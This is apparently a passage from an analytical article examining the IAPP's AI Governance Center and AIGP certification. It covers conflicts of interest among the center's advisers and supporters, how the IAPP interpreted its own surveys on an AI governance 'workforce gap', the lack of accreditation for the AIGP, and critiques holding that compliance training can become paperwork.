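The center opened with 17 advisers, a more varied group than the IAPP's present directors. According to the IAPP's launch announcement (2023), six worked in-house at companies including Microsoft, Google and IBM, four came from law firms and consultancies, and three were academics. The other four were officials from NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, the president of the nonprofit Responsible AI Institute, and a technology policy expert.

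Three of the advisers have also served as IAPP directors: Christina Montgomery (then at IBM), Simon McDougall (ZoomInfo) and Julie Brill (then at Microsoft). It is unclear which of them were directors when the board voted for the center.

Hughes told Tech Brew that the advisers would weigh in on training and certification. The privacy chiefs of Microsoft, Google and IBM therefore had a say in training people who might later question those companies' AI. The advisers also knew how large companies build and check AI, and a course written without that knowledge would probably have been worse. Their names were also good publicity, and Bloomberg Law headlined its 2023 article *Microsoft, Google Join AI Advisory Board to Prep Oversight Teams*.

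In October 2023 the IAPP hired Casovan, a former executive director of the Responsible AI Institute, to run the center. Casovan had led development of the Canadian government's policy on responsible AI. According to the IAPP (2023), the job included meeting policymakers and regulators to keep AI governance "top of mind".

### Supporters who are also customers

The IAPP launched its AIGP training on October 2, 2023, according to its press release *45 Global Organizations Commit to Training AI Governance Professionals* (2023). The release also lists the AI Governance Center's first 45 Foundational Supporters, which had together promised to train more than 1,000 employees, an average of about 22 each.

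The IAPP's AI governance "supporters" were mainly customers rather than donors. The IAPP describes them in *AI Governance Foundational Supporters* as companies that use its tools and training to build their own teams. Support evidently came in levels, since the software company Transcend, in *IAPP AI Governance Supporter* (2023), called itself the first "top-tier" supporter.

At least 16 of the 45 sell software or advice that a company might buy to govern AI or personal data:

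- Software: Credo AI, Enzai and Transcend
- Legal advice: Baker McKenzie, Bradley Arant Boult Cummings, DLA Piper, Gibson Dunn, InfoLawGroup, Kelley Drye & Warren and Sheppard Mullin
- Consulting and accounting: Alvarez & Marsal, BDO, DPO Consultancy, Grant Thornton, Securys and TechGDPR

OneTrust, another software vendor, joined on November 2, the sign-up deadline. It announced this in *Preparing organizations for the next trust frontier* (2023), which it issued from the IAPP's AI governance conference in Boston.

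Five of the 45 employ current IAPP board members: Baker McKenzie, Google, Prosus, Workday and ZoomInfo. Vodafone, also on the list, employed Mikko Niva, who chaired the board when the center opened.

A consultancy can bill clients for the staff it trains, and a software vendor needs customers who employ someone to run its product. Both gain, as the IAPP does, when more companies decide that AI governance is a job. But Air New Zealand, Pfizer and the Canadian grocer Loblaw, also on the list, don't sell governance services. They presumably signed up because they thought their staff needed the training.

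### Demand under almost any law

Strict AI laws would give employers a reason to hire or train people who know the rules. Conflicting laws would give those people more to interpret. Even with no new laws, companies would worry about lawsuits and their reputations.

The IAPP kept adding to its AI governance work after President Trump revoked a US executive order on AI in January 2025. Enzai had cited that order, then new, when it became a supporter, as one sign that governance had reached the top of the global agenda. Hiring Lab (2025), the research arm of the jobs site Indeed, found that regulation alone doesn't explain why job postings mention responsible AI more often in some countries than in others. It suggested that company reputation might matter more.

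The IAPP can stay neutral on nearly every AI bill and lose little by it. It would lose business if employers decided their current staff could manage without training, or if a law required another organization's qualification. Most of all, it needs employers to believe they are short of trained people.

### The 60% and the 20%

Hughes made that case in the October 2023 press release. Citing IAPP research, Hughes said 60% of organizations had set up an AI governance function or would probably do so within 12 months, but only 20% had a designated AI governance professional. Hughes called the difference a "workforce gap".

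The 60% comes from a survey of the IAPP's own members, which LaLonde and Kanthasamy describe in *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report*. More than 500 people in over 50 countries responded between May and July 2023. The IAPP had about 80,000 members at the time, so less than 1% took part. The accounting and consulting firm EY sponsored the report, according to an IAPP infographic (2024). The press release gives no source for the 20% beyond "IAPP research".

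The difference between the two figures isn't a measure of shortage, because the 60% includes functions that companies only expected to create, while the 20% covers people already in place. A company that planned to set up the function and appoint someone next spring would fall into the gap without having neglected anything. Many companies had also given the work to people with other titles. In the same survey, 63% of organizations had assigned AI governance duties to their privacy function.

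The sample is also a problem. People who join a privacy association and answer its survey about governance probably work for organizations that care about governance more than most, so the survey can't support Hughes's claim about "organizations" in general.

The IAPP collected these results after the center opened, so they can't have been the board's reason for creating it either. They helped promote a course the IAPP had already decided to sell. The infographic ends with a link to the AIGP, directly below the finding that 33% of respondents named a lack of training and certification as a challenge.

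Still, the survey is decent evidence that companies were giving AI work to privacy staff in 2023 and that many of those staff felt unprepared, which would be reason enough to offer a course.

### Needing people and hiring them

The IAPP repeated its survey in spring 2024 and published the results with Credo AI as *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025). Credo AI sells an AI governance platform and advisory services, according to TechIntelPro's *Credo AI Launches Global Partner Program for Trusted AI Governance*. Credo AI was also still a Foundational Supporter, according to *Credo AI's Participation in IAPP Global Privacy Summit 2024* by its employee Fuelle (2024). Fuelle later co-signed the foreword to the 2025 report. The report also quotes an HCLTech executive who holds the AIGP and recommends it to job seekers.

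Of about 670 respondents, 77% said their organization was working on AI governance, and only 10 people expected to need no more staff for it in the next year. On average, they expected to need 9.8 people. But just 8% said their organization was recruiting AI governance professionals at the time.

The most likely explanation is that employers meant to give the work to existing staff. That suits an association that sells training, because someone new to the work is a better customer for an introductory course than an experienced specialist.

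Only 13% of respondents named a lack of training or certification as a challenge, down from 33% in the 2023 survey. The AIGP course, introduced between the two surveys, may have helped, though the question may also have been worded differently. A poor understanding of AI itself was a challenge for 49%, and a course could help with that. Most respondents (64%) said their AI governance budget was too small, and paying for a course would strain it further.

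In 2026 the IAPP asked nearly 600 people to choose the biggest risks to the governance of digital technology. The most common choice, at 24%, was that politicians would give governance and compliance a lower priority, according to IAPP's *Navigate* (2026). Another 20% chose a lack of money for governance staff, practices and tools. These answers are unsurprising, since many of the respondents earn their living from governance. In *Digital Risk Report 2026*, LaLonde and Jones (2026) concluded that the turmoil gave risk professionals an opportunity to become "indispensable leaders".

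Data from outside the IAPP point to a smaller and less distinct profession:

- Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that AI-specific governance roles grew by 17% in 2025. Zweifel-Keegan discussed the figure in an IAPP column under the heading "Rapid professionalization", but 17% growth from a small base could still be few jobs.
- Hiring Lab found that 0.9% of AI-related job postings mentioned responsible AI in 2025, on average across 22 countries. The share had been close to zero in 2019.
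- *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026), a study of 1,143 US privacy job postings, found AI-related language in 51% of them. It appeared in legal, compliance and governance jobs alike, and did not form an occupation of its own. Because the study covered only privacy jobs, it would have missed AI governance posts in, say, an engineering department.
- ISACA, which competes with the IAPP in certification, found that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year.

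AI governance work is growing. Most of it seems to go to people who already have another job, in teams that may be shrinking. There is much less evidence that employers are searching for thousands of specialists they can't find.

### A map of the profession

The IAPP's own research moved in a similar direction. On September 30, 2026, the IAPP published a classification of AI governance jobs, which Casovan introduces in *AI Governance Skills Framework*. Casovan wrote that the work is "not just one thing" and belongs to no single role. The framework sorts the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance.

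The IAPP built it using its surveys from 2023 to 2026, outside research, and public job descriptions it collected between January and July 2026. It borrowed the template from a framework for cybersecurity jobs by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The center's advisers and other experts commented on drafts.

The IAPP collected only job descriptions that explicitly called for AI governance work. This is a sensible way to learn what such jobs involve, but it can't show how many employers need them, so it doesn't answer Casovan's question of whether every organization needs an AI governance manager.

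Casovan openly links the classification to training. It gives the IAPP a baseline for its research and courses, and it should help the association work out what further education people need. The IAPP once matched its courses to a government list of skills and is now writing its own list. Others can use the framework too, and a shared vocabulary would help a company whose lawyers and engineers each assume that the other group is checking a system. But the framework's eight kinds of work also give the IAPP eight groups of people to teach, rather than the one group that a narrow definition of the profession would have given it.

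### Casovan's middle road

Because the IAPP is neutral on policy, its staff cannot take sides on proposals to slow AI development. In *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, dated December 2, Casovan looked for common ground instead.

Casovan described two broad outlooks. In the US, particularly on the coasts, people were talking mostly about catastrophic risk, and Casovan cited new essays by Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Elsewhere, especially in Europe, people worried more about AI systems already in use, which the EU's AI Act covers. Casovan found the same themes in both outlooks: people should direct the growth of AI, stay involved throughout a system's life, and carry out independent audits and evaluations.

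The argument is weak because it rests on a belief in people that hardly anyone would dispute. The two camps disagree about which dangers matter most and whether companies should slow down, and sharing that belief doesn't settle either question. Casovan also broadens the meaning of "people." The quoted line from Amodei is about those who build AI and the societies that govern it. Casovan adds those who buy, use and govern AI at work, a group that includes much of the IAPP's membership.

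Having more trained people at work is a fairly good answer to concerns about biased hiring software, but a much weaker answer to the fear that AI will become too capable for people to supervise, because human oversight might then fail.

In the more specific parts of the column, Casovan mentions calls for auditors inside frontier AI companies and bills that would require independent verification. Those jobs would need competent people, and saying so isn't just salesmanship. Casovan may well have reached the same view working elsewhere. But the IAPP lets its staff recommend very little besides professionalization, so its columnists are likely to draw that lesson from most of the year's news.

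### Who checks the exam

The main internal safeguard is the Certification Advisory Board. Under the bylaws, it independently decides the exams' content, question format and passing score. The center's advisers can make suggestions, but neither they nor sales executives have the authority to change the exam.

The Certification Advisory Board's independence has limits. The "IAPP certification body", a term the bylaws don't define, selects its members. The directors can also intervene if the board breaks the law, a contract, industry standards or its own policies, or if it "otherwise puts the organization at risk". A new pass mark that halved the number of successful candidates might arguably count as such a risk, though the IAPP requires any intervention to protect the integrity of the certification process. These rules don't cover marketing, so the board could run a fair exam while the IAPP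 overstated how many employers need it.

The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredits some of the IAPP's certifications, but apparently not the AIGP. IAPP's *ANAB Accreditation* lists four privacy certifications accredited under ISO 17024, an international standard for bodies that certify people. The AIGP is not one of them, and it was still missing from the list on IAPP's *Certification* page in September 2026. On the accreditation page, the IAPP calls itself the only association with accredited global certifications in "digital responsibility", a term it uses to cover both privacy and AI governance. An employer who reads this quickly could easily assume that the AIGP is accredited.

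The AIGP may lack accreditation because it doesn't yet have enough test data. The IAPP has given that reason for not seeking accreditation for its smallest privacy certifications, and the AIGP exam dates only from 2024. But TRECCERT, a competitor, has announced that the same board accredited its certifications for people who implement or audit ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organization. Those certifications cover only that standard, so an employer who wants someone to audit against it may prefer them. The AIGP is broader and suits a person who needs an overview of AI, its risks and the laws that apply.

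### Does certification improve oversight?

Accreditation would show that the AIGP exam is sound, but not that AIGP holders catch more problems than other people in the same jobs. The IAPP's surveys don't show this either.

Kanthasamy and Jones (2025), in *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, surveyed more than 1,600 people and found higher median salaries among those with an IAPP certification, and higher still among those with several. They say the results aren't meant to prove cause and effect, but conclude that people with more qualifications tend to be more valuable to their employers. Experience could explain much of the difference, since senior people are paid more and have had longer to earn certifications. At least 77% of the respondents held an IAPP certification, which leaves a small and perhaps unusual group to compare them with.

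A better test would compare how often similar companies with and without AIGP holders found harmful faults before release. If that isn't possible, researchers could give both groups the same flawed system to review. The IAPP could help by sharing anonymized exam data, and a favorable result would benefit it more than another salary survey.

### The charge of paper compliance

Some scholars doubt that trained compliance staff change much. The legal scholar Ari Waldman argued this about privacy in *Industry Unbound* (2021), based on interviews and observation inside technology companies. According to Waldman, privacy staff often want to protect people, but their employers turn the work into policies, assessments and records. Executives can show these to a regulator while engineers keep designing products that collect as much data as before. In "Privacy Law's False Promise" (2020), Waldman drew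 on the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who found that courts came to accept companies' own anti-discrimination procedures as evidence that they obeyed the law.

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan had given a more hopeful account in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They interviewed privacy officers in the US and four European countries, and found that those with seniority and room for judgment could bring privacy into business decisions. Each account could be true of different companies. Privacy officers may hold the same certificate whether they report to the chief executive or fill in forms three levels down.

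Much of Waldman's criticism also applies to AI, because companies are reusing their privacy processes to govern it. In the survey that the IAPP cited at the center's launch, over 40% of those designing AI governance were using existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk. If a privacy assessment was an empty form, adding a few questions about AI won't improve it. The IAPP also observes in its 2025 report, based on its case studies, that companies often have a written AI policy but no dedicated staff until AI becomes central to their strategy.

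AI is different because staff can often test the system itself. They can measure whether it makes more mistakes about one group of people than another, or attack it to see how it fails. A failed test is harder to explain away than a badly completed questionnaire. According to a case study in the same report, any employee at the Canadian telecoms company TELUS can join a team that looks for weaknesses in AI tools before their release, though this is the company's own account.

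The AIGP can teach someone to recognize a bad test result, but only their employer can authorize them to act on it by delaying a launch.
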